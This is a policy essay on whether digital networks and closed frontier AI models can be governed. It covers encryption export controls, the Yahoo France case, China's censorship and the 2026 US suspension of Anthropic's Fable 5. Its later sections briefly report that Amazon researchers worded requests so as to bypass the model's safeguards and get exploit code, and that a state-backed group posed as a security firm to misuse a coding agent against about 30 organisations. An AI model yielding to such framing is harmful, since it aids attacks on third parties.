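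Montana's law also can't restrain Congress, and it doesn't give anyone a right to use a private company's closed model. The state legislature can repeal it or make exceptions in later statutes by an ordinary vote, so in practice it restrains agencies and local governments more than legislators. Supporters in New Hampshire have instead proposed a constitutional amendment, which a later legislature couldn't undo without voters' approval.

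## The claim that digital networks cannot be governed, and how it fared

A legal right to free speech or to compute matters most when a government could enforce rules restricting either. Many cyberlibertarians thought the internet hardly needed such a right, because governments would fail to enforce their rules there.

Barlow's Declaration also denied that governments had any right to rule the internet, and people often confuse this with the claim that governments are unable to rule it. Goldsmith's *Against Cyberanarchy*, a 1998 law-review article, gives the example of a Seattle company that sells *Lady Chatterley's Lover* online to a reader in Singapore, where the book is illegal. Whether Singapore may legitimately apply its law to the company is a separate question from whether it has the power to keep the book off the reader's computer, and it could have either the right or the power without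 the other.

### Gilmore's remark and "Law and Borders"

The best-known version of the claim about power is a remark usually credited to John Gilmore, that the net "interprets censorship as damage and routes around it". O'Toole (2021), in *Quote*, traced it to Howard Rheingold's book *The Virtual Community*, first printed in September 1993. O'Toole also reports that Rheingold has since said Gilmore "later denied being the source". However, an explanation of the remark circulates under Gilmore's name.

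According to that explanation, the remark first referred to Usenet, a system of discussion groups whose messages passed between many computers. If one operator refused to carry a message, neighbouring computers received it by another path. Similarly, when a cable breaks, internet routers send data by whatever path still works. But routers can't detect selective censorship, so they don't route around a machine that forwards everything except one banned page. The remark therefore fits a network with many independent paths much better than one with a single controlled exit.

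In a 1994 *Wired* article, excerpted in Elon University's collection, Barlow suggested that the net's design might make a constitutional guarantee of free expression unnecessary.

Johnson and Post (1996) made the fullest legal argument in *Law And Borders*. They began with why law normally follows territory. A government has power over the people in its territory, and what those people do mostly affects others nearby. The residents have the best claim to make the rules, and a traveller who crosses the border knows that the rules have changed. Johnson and Post argued that none of this holds online, because a website in Brazil affects Brazilians no more than one in Belgium does, and a reader usually has no idea where either is.

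They concluded that a government cannot reliably keep out forbidden material, because too much data crosses the border for officials to inspect and a determined user can make a connection appear to come from somewhere else. In their view, this leaves it two bad options: ban the internet and lose the trade it brings, or try to impose its own law on the whole network. They compared such a government to a medieval lord who must either block the silk trade or claim to rule the known world. They also argued that if Minnesota may regulate a foreign gambling site because Minnesotans can open it, Iraq may regulate an American site for the same reason.

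Johnson and Post were more careful than Barlow. They called border controls futile "at least in countries that hope to participate in global commerce", so an isolated state that controlled its network would not disprove their claim. They also expected system operators and users to make rules for their own parts of the internet, and asked governments to defer to them unless the rules damaged the vital interests of people who never used those parts. This exception is broad, since online libel can harm someone who doesn't own a computer.

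Part of their case about legitimacy depends on their case about power. It seems unfair to apply French law to a website that can't tell which of its readers are French. Once the website can tell, that objection no longer applies, though someone could still argue that users understand their own communities better than French lawmakers do.

### The replies: local targets and network design

Goldsmith answered that online dealings involve people and equipment in real places. He agreed that a country can rarely punish a foreign website that has no staff or property there. But it can fine the local people who use the site, make local internet providers block it, and regulate the hardware and software used to access it. These measures won't stop everyone, but they make the site harder to reach, which may be all the government needs.

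Goldsmith also accepted that people online could settle many matters among themselves, such as which country's law governs a sale. But a contract binds only those who agree to it. Companies that fix prices by email harm customers who took no part in the exchange, and the email users cannot agree to rules on those customers' behalf. Goldsmith claimed only that regulating the internet was feasible and that ordinary principles of jurisdiction allowed it, not that it was wise.

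Both sides cited an early case. In December 1995 the Bavarian authorities threatened to prosecute CompuServe, an American online service with staff and servers in Germany, for carrying discussion groups that broke German pornography law. CompuServe could not block the groups for Germans alone, so it blocked them for all its customers worldwide. Sceptics of regulation saw this as one German state censoring the world. Goldsmith pointed out that CompuServe then gave its German customers filtering software instead, and began looking for a way to block material only in Germany.

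Lawrence Lessig, another law professor, treated that search as a sign of where the whole internet was going. In *Code v2*, the second edition of his 1999 book, Lessig (2006) compared two university networks of the mid-1990s. Chicago let people go online without identifying themselves, while Harvard required identification and could trace what each person did. Both networks ran on the same internet protocols, but Harvard had added a layer of control.

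The original internet, like Chicago's network, did not reveal who a user was, where the user was or what the data contained. A state that wants to keep pornography from children in Pennsylvania needs to know all three. Lessig argued that these gaps came from a particular design, and that companies were already closing them because shops wanted to know who was paying and advertisers wanted to know where their audience lived. Governments could encourage the change by, for example, making card companies pay for online fraud when the buyer had shown no digital identification.

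Lessig's better-known point is that technical design regulates people. He had already suggested in *The Laws of Cyberspace* (Lessig, 1998) that a password prompt keeps people out whether or not any law does. Programmers therefore make a kind of rule, and a government that can influence them can regulate everyone who uses their software. Lessig feared that commerce and government together would produce a network far easier to control than ordinary life. On his argument, the claim that the internet could not be governed was largely true of the internet of 1995 and became less true as its design changed.

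In 2006 Goldsmith and Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia, published a history of these disputes, *Who Controls the Internet?* They mainly argue that states control the internet by acting on local intermediaries, the companies that users depend on. *Tangled Web*, a review of the book, lists internet providers, search engines, credit card companies and banks as examples. A few entrepreneurs tried to escape these intermediaries by setting up a "data haven" on an abandoned wartime gun platform in the North Sea. The venture failed, and even customers beyond the reach of any court would have needed a way to pay.

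In a mixed review of Jack Goldsmith and Tim Wu's *Who Controls the Internet?*, Movius (2007) objected that they had made their task easy by treating Barlow's Declaration as the main view to refute. She also thought they paid too little attention to people who get around controls. Both complaints are reasonable. Barlow's version is so extreme that almost any successful law refutes it, while the more modest claim that determined people will usually find a way around controls has held up much better.

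### Encryption

Encryption is the strongest evidence for the claim that digital networks cannot be governed. In the early 1990s, US export rules treated strong encryption software as a weapon. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program that gave home computer users encryption governments would struggle to break. In June 1991 someone posted it to Usenet, and copies soon reached other countries. Programmers in the Netherlands and New Zealand helped write the second version, which was released from outside the United States in 1992.

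Federal prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years. He maintained that he had not put the program on the internet himself (IEEE, *Case Closed on Zimmermann PGP Investigation*, 1996). The prosecutors dropped the case on 11 January 1996, in a letter that his lawyer passed on to the cypherpunks (text in Dubois, *News Release*, 1996). The prosecutor, William Keane, warned people not to conclude that the internet was "now free for export", according to a newspaper report quoted in McCullagh's *Re* (1996). No court ever decided whether posting a program online counted as exporting it.

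As Philip Karn's case had shown, the export rules did not cover code printed in a book. In 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete source code as a book. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned the printed code of a newer version, which ran to more than 6,000 pages, and released the result from Norway. The work took over 1,000 hours, and anyone in the world could then copy the program for free. Critics quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *Computer Software Writer Won't Be Prosecuted* thought the program's worldwide circulation made the law unenforceable, and in PGP's case they were right.

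The government had meanwhile tried to shape the technology instead of confining it. The Clipper chip, announced in April 1993, encrypted telephone calls with a key built into each device. Two federal agencies would each hold half of that key. During a call, the chip transmitted data identifying itself so that officials with legal authority could look up the two halves, combine them and listen. According to Lessig, the Clinton administration first considered banning all other encryption, met fierce opposition, and then subsidised Clipper, hoping that the cheapest product would become the standard.

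Few people outside government bought Clipper. The encryption method was secret, so independent experts could not check it, and foreign customers had no reason to want a telephone that the US government could tap. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that users could also evade the wiretap. The receiving chip verified the identifying block with a checksum of only 16 bits, or 65,536 possible values. A computer could try random blocks until one passed, usually in less than an hour, and the call would then go through without giving officials a usable key. Clipper failed mainly because nobody needed it, since software such as PGP did the same job on computers people already owned.

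The export rules worked much better on companies. Lessig points out that Netscape and IBM were not going to break federal law to sell their products, even if a hobbyist could easily post a file. The government generally let companies export only weak encryption, with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values for an eavesdropper to try, and each extra bit doubles that number, so a 128-bit key has roughly 300 trillion trillion times as many. Netscape therefore made a browser with strong encryption for Americans and one with weak encryption for everyone else. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by the weak version in eight days, using computers at his institute and others he borrowed.

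The export controls failed to keep strong encryption from people who sought it out, but they did keep it out of many products that ordinary people used. A careful criminal could use PGP, while a foreign shopper entering a card number got weak protection, which was close to the opposite of what the government wanted. The controls also continued to weaken security after they ended. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could force many browsers to fall back on the old export-strength keys, which a large share of secure websites still accepted.

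The government retreated in two stages. In November 1996 President Clinton moved civilian encryption from the State Department's weapons list to the Commerce Department, whose rules let companies export products with somewhat stronger, 56-bit keys if they promised to develop a way for officials to recover the keys. In 1998 the EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that broke a 56-bit key in under three days, which made the concession look small. Foreign competitors were also multiplying, and in 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries. In January 2000 the government allowed companies to sell encryption of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review. It also lifted most restrictions on published source code, the subject of Bernstein's lawsuit.

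The US government lacked the power to control PGP, but in 1999 it could still control commercial encryption products. It chose to give up most of that power because using it hurt American companies and their customers without keeping much encryption from foreigners. Cyberlibertarians often tell this as a story of a state that lacked the power to control a technology, which is true only of PGP. Governments can still control commercial products. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering its strongest encryption for online backups to new users in Britain after the British government demanded access. British customers can still encrypt files themselves with free software, but far more people accept whatever their phone provides.

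### Yahoo and the French court

In 2000 Yahoo ran an auction site on servers in California where people sold Nazi memorabilia, among other things. Displaying such objects was a crime in France. A French anti-racism group and a French Jewish students' group sued Yahoo and its French subsidiary in Paris, and in May a judge ordered Yahoo to make the auctions inaccessible from France. Jerry Yang, Yahoo's co-founder, called filtering users by nationality "very naïve", as quoted in Rough Type's *The old-world internet*. Yahoo told the court that complying was technically impossible.

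The judge asked three experts whether Yahoo could identify its French users. According to the County Court of Paris' *Interim Court Order* (2000), they estimated that it could identify some 70 percent of them. Every computer on the internet has a numerical address, and a provider can give its customers only the addresses allotted to it. The French providers' association reported that about 79 percent of its members' connections used addresses identifiable as French, and its members served 87 percent of people who went online from home. Multiplying the two figures gives about 69 percent, close to the experts' estimate. Most of the remaining French users had international providers such as AOL, whose French customers appeared to be in Virginia, and some deliberately hid their addresses.

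Two of the experts thought Yahoo could reach almost 90 percent by asking users with ambiguous addresses to declare their nationality. The third, Vinton Cerf, who had helped design the internet's basic protocols, objected that people could lie, that many would find the question intrusive, and that Yahoo would be questioning users worldwide to satisfy one French court. His objections were sound, but they showed only that filtering would be imperfect and annoying, whereas Yahoo had claimed it was impossible.

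The judge found better evidence in Yahoo's own conduct. Yahoo already showed French visitors advertisements in French, so it evidently had some idea where they were, and it would learn the delivery address when a French buyer won an auction. It also refused to auction human organs, drugs and live animals, so it could exclude goods when it wanted to. In November 2000 the judge gave the company three months to comply, after which it would owe 100,000 francs (then roughly $13,000) a day.

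In early 2001 Yahoo banned items associated with hate groups from all its auctions, for reasons it said were independent of the French order. According to the Ninth Circuit's *Yahoo! Inc. v. La Ligue Contre Le Racisme et L'Antisemitisme* (2006), the ban removed much of what the order covered, but copies of *Mein Kampf* and stamps bearing swastikas stayed on sale. France never collected a penalty. In a suit brought by Yahoo, an American trial judge ruled in 2001 that enforcing the order in the United States would violate the First Amendment. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the suit on procedural grounds in 2006, with its judges divided over the reason, so the constitutional question stayed open.

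In the *Financial Times* article *Yahoo! Brought To Earth*, Goldsmith argued that the French ruling was a sensible compromise. A country can enforce its rules only against companies with assets there. A small American site with no French office could therefore ignore the order, while a multinational would have to obey local law, as multinationals always have. To deal with offshore sites, France would need to regulate its own internet providers, users and banks.

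Movius reasonably objected that the case doesn't show filtering technology enforcing French law, because Yahoo removed the goods for everyone. Americans lost access to auctions that were legal in America, just as CompuServe's customers had lost their discussion groups. If Yahoo was telling the truth about its motives, the case doesn't show that the order worked either. But it does show that the technical excuse was false. Websites now routinely work out which country a visitor is in, mostly to sell advertising and to honour film licences, and it is no longer surprising when a court asks them to do it for legal reasons.

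### China's filters

In March 2000 President Clinton was trying to persuade Congress to grant China permanent normal trade status. In a speech in Washington, he acknowledged that China was trying to crack down on the internet (Clinton, 2000, *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*). The audience laughed when he said "Good luck!" and compared the effort to trying "to nail Jell-O to the wall".

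The argument behind his joke was that China would stay poor if it refused the internet and lose control if it accepted it. He said that in a knowledge economy, innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand". The number of internet addresses in China had risen from 2 million to 9 million in a year, and he expected more than 20 million by the end of 2000. Johnson and Post had described a medieval lord facing the same choice.

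China did not have to choose between the internet's economic benefits and political control. It now has more than a billion internet users and some of the world's largest technology companies, and the Communist Party still decides what most of those users can read. Goldsmith and Wu, quoted by Movius, wrote that China wanted an internet "free enough" to support its economy and "closed enough" to contain political threats. China had largely built such an internet by 2006.

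The system has two main parts. Data enters and leaves China through a few gateways run by state-controlled carriers. Equipment there checks traffic against lists of banned sites and can return a false address or break the connection when it finds a match. Inside China, the law makes websites and apps responsible for what users post, and they use large numbers of people and programs to delete banned posts. They must also verify their users' identities, which closes the first of the gaps that Lessig described. Blocking Google, Facebook and YouTube strengthened these domestic controls, because it left most people using Chinese services whose owners live within reach of the police.

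People can get around the filters with a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted connection to a computer abroad that fetches the banned pages. The government has again targeted intermediaries, prosecuting people who sell unlicensed VPNs and, in 2017, getting Apple to remove many VPN apps from its Chinese store. It has never stopped every user, and academics, exporters and programmers often rely on VPNs.

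Yet most people don't try to get around censorship. The economists Yuyu Chen and David Yang gave students at two Beijing universities free access to an uncensored internet for 18 months and published the results in 2019. Nearly half never used it, and almost none of the rest spent time on blocked foreign news sites until the researchers encouraged them to. Students who were encouraged kept reading them afterwards and came to distrust their government more. Censorship therefore worked partly by making foreign news inconvenient to people who did not yet know they wanted it, whereas Gilmore assumed that readers were already looking for a way around it.

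Defenders of the old view can still point to the internet's resilience. Brian Carpenter, an engineer who helped to develop its standards, wrote in 2021 that it remained "remarkably hard to switch off, even in totalitarian states" (quoted in Goodfellow (2021), in *A paper*). But Egypt's government switched it off easily, though keeping it off was expensive. In January 2011, during mass protests, the government told the country's few large internet providers to disconnect, and almost all of them did so within an hour. It restored the connection after five days. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, estimated the direct cost of the shutdown at $90 million, and the president still fell from power.

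### Five conditions for control

The outcomes make more sense after separating PGP from the encryption that companies sold. Five conditions account for most of the differences.

| Control is easier when | PGP | Companies' encryption products | Yahoo's auctions | Foreign websites in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A few intermediaries handle the activity | No, any user could pass it on | Yes, a few large software companies | Yes, one company with a French subsidiary | Yes, a few state-controlled carriers |
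| Copying is costly | No | No, but large companies obeyed the rules | Yes, a rival had to attract its own buyers and sellers | No for a page, yes for a whole service |
| The activity needs scarce equipment | No, a home computer was enough | No | No | Yes, international cables and gateways |
| Foreign supply is small or blockable | No | Less and less during the 1990s | Partly, other foreign sites could sell the goods | Yes, it had to pass the gateways |
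| Lawful users suffer little | No, they lost privacy | No, they got weak security | Mostly, though Americans lost legal auctions | No, but the government accepted the cost |

The number of intermediaries matters because officials have to watch each one. In 1994, when Congress wanted police to be able to tap digital telephone networks, it needed only the telephone companies to cooperate, and they were few and easy to inspect. Lessig added that the kind of intermediary also matters, because volunteers who write software out of conviction may defy a government, while a company with shareholders usually won't. As businesses took over from volunteers, the internet became easier to govern even where the technology stayed the same.

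A file is easier to copy than a service. A person who had PGP on a disk could use it forever without Zimmermann's help, and no order to Zimmermann could take it back. Anybody could copy the listings on Yahoo's auction site, but the site was valuable because buyers and sellers gathered there, and copying the listings would not bring those people to a new site.

A state can guard scarce physical equipment even when information moves freely. China had this advantage with its international cables. The US government tried to create the same advantage with the Clipper chip by tying encryption to special hardware. It failed because people could already encrypt on ordinary computers, so the government couldn't make the equipment scarce by decree.

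Nearly everything that China's filters block comes from abroad. This suggests that foreign supply does not always defeat a control, although it is often treated as decisive. Foreign supply defeats a control when it can reach users by a route that the state does not watch, or when the people the state wants to stop live in other countries and can buy from each other, as with American export rules.

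How long a government keeps an effective control depends on how much it harms lawful users. In January 2013 China blocked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and restored it within days, after Chinese programmers protested, but it has never restored Facebook. An authoritarian government can usually impose more of this harm than a democratic one, which has to answer to companies, courts and voters, so what China can do is weak evidence of what the United States could do.

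How well a control must work also depends on the harm it is meant to prevent. Goldsmith and Lessig both insisted that a control need not be perfect to be effective, and for most laws they are right. If a filter stops 90 percent of French users from seeing Nazi auctions, it prevents about 90 percent of the offence. But some harms need only one person to get through. Suppose 20 people try to obtain a dangerous file, and each has an independent 10 percent chance of getting past the filter. The chance that all of them fail is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, so at least one will probably succeed. If that person can then copy the file for the others, the filter has achieved very little. To prevent this kind of harm, a government has to act before the first copy gets out, but American prosecutors opened their investigation of PGP more than a year after foreigners had begun to use it.

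## Closed frontier models: what governments can control

PGP spread beyond government control because every user received a working copy and could pass it on. Users of a closed frontier model never receive a copy, so a government that wants to cut off their access only has to stop the developer, or a supplier the developer can't replace.

Closed models meet three of the five conditions that made parts of the internet governable: there are few intermediaries, the service is hard to copy, and the equipment is scarce. They meet the other two less well, because Chinese companies offer substitutes and cutting off a model overnight may harm lawful users who depend on it. In June 2026, the US government unintentionally tested all five conditions.

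### From the chip factory to the hosted service

Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the smallest circuits onto silicon. TSMC in Taiwan uses them to make about 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. Nvidia designs most of the chips that train AI, and Google, Amazon and AMD design most of the rest outside China. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the fast memory these chips need.

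The United States can regulate much of this chain without owning it. Its foreign direct product rule can extend American export law to a chip made in Taiwan if the factory used certain American software or equipment, as advanced factories do. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted the sale of advanced AI chips, and the tools for making them, to China. According to Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026), some commentators described the aim as "choking off" Chinese access to advanced AI. The 2022 rule covered chips that exceeded both a limit on calculating speed and a limit on how fast they exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia promptly designed a version for China with slower connections, and a year later Commerce tightened the rule.

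The chips then go into data centres, which are hard to hide. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) found that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in their sample and China about 15 percent. The largest machine in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips and needed 300 megawatts of power, about as much as 250,000 homes use. Anyone building on that scale needs a grid connection, permits and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.

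Few developers can afford to use such machines. In *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) estimated that GPT-4 cost about $40 million in chips and energy to train, and that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. Epoch AI, a research group, later put the cost of Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about $490 million. After another year of growth at the same rate, the largest runs of mid-2026 would cost about $1.2 billion, excluding salaries and failed experiments. In *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) put infrastructure spending by the biggest AI infrastructure companies at roughly $725 billion for 2026.

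The last chokepoint is the hosted service. Customers get access to Anthropic's models directly from Anthropic or through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, usually with an account and payment details, and Anthropic can cut off any customer.

### The case for compute governance

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) was the first full statement of the case for regulating AI through its hardware. An AI system needs data, algorithms and compute. Data and algorithms are information, so they leak, and one person's use of them doesn't stop anyone else's. Sastry and colleagues argued that compute is easier to govern for four reasons:

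- Large training runs need thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, which officials can detect.
- A chip is a physical object, so a seller can withhold it and only one owner can have it.
- Officials can count chips and estimate how many calculations they perform.
- Very few companies make the chips or the machines that produce them.

A government could use control over computing power to find out who is training powerful models, direct resources towards useful work such as safety research, and enforce rules. To identify who was training such models, President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. To enforce a safety rule, a government could cut off the chip supply of a company that broke it. Sastry and colleagues also discussed chips that would refuse to join a large cluster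 without authorisation, though they treated this as speculative.

They acknowledged that inspectors in data centres might see private data and trade secrets, and that a government that decides who gets chips could reward its friends, so they wanted to leave small-scale computing alone. Compute is also a crude measure of danger, since a modest model trained on biological data could help a weapon-maker more than a much larger chatbot could. A cyberlibertarian could accept all four reasons, agree that compute governance is feasible, and conclude that people should fear it.

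### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of trusted organisations could use it, for defending computer systems. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then worded requests in a way that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities its safeguards should have kept it from discussing. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. The government learned of the researchers' findings.

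Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. He required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could access either model, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times (2026). He did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply.

The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened in the hours before the letter. David Sacks said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw Fable 5, and that Anthropic had refused. He said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow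 bypass, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws.

Lutnick's order covered ordinary exports, which leave the country, and "deemed exports," which occur inside the United States when someone releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person. Citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign, but people on temporary work visas do. If an engineer in San Jose shows a controlled chip design to an Indian colleague on such a visa, the law treats the design as having been exported to India. The order therefore applied to some of Anthropic's staff, including people who might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

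Lutnick's order also ruled out filtering by internet address, which the French court had asked of Yahoo, because the order depended on nationality. Such a filter would have admitted a French student in Boston and blocked an American tourist in Paris. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and each mistake might have broken the law. Even a check that caught 99 percent of 10 million foreign users would have let in 100,000. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening.

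### How the controls ended, and the request to OpenAI

Mythos 5 came back first. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that on 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for approved organisations, listed in an attachment to a second letter. The exemption covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) noted that the letter did not deal with Fable 5. For a few days, Mythos 5 was therefore available while Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, was not. This is understandable, because the government knew who would be using Mythos 5.

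Anthropic meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognise the Amazon technique. The company reported that the classifier blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. Government testers examined the new safeguards. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity.

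Two White House offices asked OpenAI, but did not order it, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to partners approved by the government. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI complied and opened GPT-5.6 to about 20 companies on 26 June. It said publicly that such a process should not become "the long-term default", according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026).

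After further government tests, OpenAI released the model broadly on 9 July. A source said the administration had given it a green light, but a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The official pointed to Trump's executive order of 2 June, which set up voluntary testing of new models and ruled out mandatory licences.

The official was technically right, but Commerce had taken a competitor's best models off the market two weeks before OpenAI agreed to the limits, and Sam Altman had discussed GPT-5.6 with Lutnick. Because there are so few frontier developers, and each is in regular contact with Washington, an official can restrict a release without using any legal power. Lessig had expected governments to work through companies this way, though he was thinking of much larger industries.

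### Whether using a hosted model is an export

A government's ability to stop an activity doesn't give it the legal right to do so. Export law has long covered software, so nobody disputes that the Commerce Department can control some code. According to Tech Policy Press, the novelty is in using rules about separate transfers of an identifiable thing to regulate a continuing service.

Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that it now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The method is quick because it avoids public consultation, and Commerce had used it before to stop chip sales to China. But the section of the rules that Lutnick cited concerns military intelligence in a limited set of countries, such as Russia, China and Venezuela. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he applied it to every foreign national in the world,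 without naming a military use for either model.

The essay's main objection is that letting a foreigner use Fable 5 does not "release" technology. The weights are plainly technology, and giving them to a foreigner would release them, but a person who asks Fable 5 to correct a spreadsheet never sees the weights, the model's design or its source code. Commerce decided in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules.

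The Commerce Department could argue that users can work out a model's underlying technology from its answers. Through distillation, a rival can train its own model on another model's answers, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. The essay compares this risk to that of sharing object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. A skilled person can laboriously recover something like the source code from object code, yet the rules expressly exclude object code from deemed exports. The essay concludes that the risk of distillation likewise shouldn't make ordinary use of a model count as a release.

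Rozenshtein considered a different theory, under which a model's answers are controlled technology when they contain information needed to build, say, cyberattack tools. That theory fits a ban on certain answers much better than a ban on all use, unless the government can show that Anthropic's filters don't work, which the two sides disputed. Rozenshtein still called the framework plausible on its face. He also noted that in January the House had passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

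The objectors have the stronger case on the text of the rules, though courts often give the government latitude on national security. The courts may never settle the question. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The government had ended Karn's and Bernstein's lawsuits in a similar way, by relaxing the rules before a final ruling.

The Commerce Department's internal process was also limited. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and were not legally required to.

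### The comparison with encryption

Several commentators saw the episode as a repeat of the 1990s. Sherman (2026), in *Why AI models like Claude Fable and Mythos defy traditional export control* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, argued that export controls have worked far less well on software and data than on physical goods. Cody (2026), in *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold*, gave two examples: the government's failure to contain encryption, and the 2013 decision by the 41 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, to restrict "intrusion software". The definition also covered tools that security testers use every day, and the US Commerce Department withdrew its proposed rule after protests.

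Cody accepted that chip controls have slowed China, because chips are heavy and come from few factories. But a trained model is a file that anyone can send in seconds, so he concluded that controlling it is not feasible.

This argument does not apply to Fable 5, because nobody had distributed the model file. For nineteen days the public could not use the model anywhere, even with a VPN, because there was no public service to connect to. The letter to Anthropic took effect within hours, on a model that the company said hundreds of millions of people could use.

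The better comparison is with the weakened browser that Netscape made for foreigners. Netscape obeyed the export rules, as Anthropic did, and in both cases the restrictions hurt lawful customers while foreign competitors offered alternatives. Cody's argument is stronger here. Commerce did not restrict OpenAI's GPT-5.5, although Britain's AI Security Institute had found that it could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one attempt out of ten. Anthropic later tested other models on the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Several less capable models found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, a Chinese open-weight model, and every model tested could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit.

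Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and the government has published no evidence to check it against. If the result is correct, Commerce had complete control over Fable 5 but very little control over the ability it was worried about.

Hosting a model doesn't stop every misuse either. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-backed group had used Anthropic's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations, and got past the safeguards by posing as a security company. Cody took this as proof that no export rule could have prevented the attack. He is probably right about export rules, but because Anthropic hosted the model, it could at least see the requests and ban the accounts.

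### Whether the order was wise

The government had reason to worry. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind safeguards, and officials had just learned that someone had bypassed some of them. They could not determine over a weekend whether the gap was small. Anthropic had warned that making the safeguards impossible to bypass was probably not achievable.

A ban on foreigners was a strange response to that worry, though. American criminals can attack hospitals too, and the order as written left every American free to use the bypass. It became a general suspension only because Anthropic could not separate its foreign customers from its American ones. If the safeguards had not failed, it is hard to see what the ban was for, and if they had, the logical order would have been a temporary suspension for all users.

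The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises the process more than the result. Export controls normally target a defined use, such as building a weapon, but this one cut off an entire class of people from a service. No company could have planned for it, because the Commerce Department had published no criteria. The Atlantic Council proposes public criteria for restricting a model. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the department's AI testing body, would evaluate models, and the export bureau would act only on the center's written findings. Congress would see each finding within 48 hours, and emergency orders would expire after 30 days unless officials renewed them with new evidence.

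These rules are sensible, but the time limit would not have helped here, since the shutdown lasted less than 30 days. A written finding might have helped, because officials would have had to explain what Fable 5 could do that GPT-5.5 couldn't, and Anthropic could have contested their answer. Anthropic says it wants the government to be able to block dangerous releases through a fair statutory process, so on this point the company and its critics in Washington are closer than they appear.

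The EFF objected to the control itself. It argued that people need the best AI tools to exercise their freedom of expression, and that withholding them makes nobody safer when adversaries have AI that is nearly as capable. More than 100 cybersecurity leaders also signed an open letter making Anthropic's point that defenders routinely use the disputed abilities. The EFF's safety argument depends on how close adversaries' AI is to the withheld models. If a closed model were a year ahead of anything an attacker could otherwise get, a few weeks of delay could give defenders time to repair important systems.

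Free-market writers split over the directive. In R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* (2026), Mark Dalton called it a bad idea applied badly, as one would expect from Adam Thierer's think tank. Some investors' objection to requiring government permission evidently depended on who was president. Masnick (2026), in *The VCs Who Screamed That Biden Would Kill Powerful AI Models*, noticed that some who had accused President Biden of planning to shut down powerful models were now cheering Trump for doing it.

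The Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, a French advisory council, saw the Fable shutdown as the arrival of a long-feared American "kill switch". It recalled that Adobe had suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 to comply with an order from Trump. The day after the Fable shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model for anyone to download and advertised it as free of borders. Each use of the switch gives foreign customers a reason to move to models that the U.S. government can't turn off, so using it often weakens the government's power.

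### What could weaken control

Theft of a closed model's weights could suddenly end control of the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, RAND Corporation, 2024) lists 38 ways an attacker might steal them, from bribing an employee to exploiting a flaw in the servers. Governments therefore have a reason to regulate how developers guard their weights, whether or not they support licensing.

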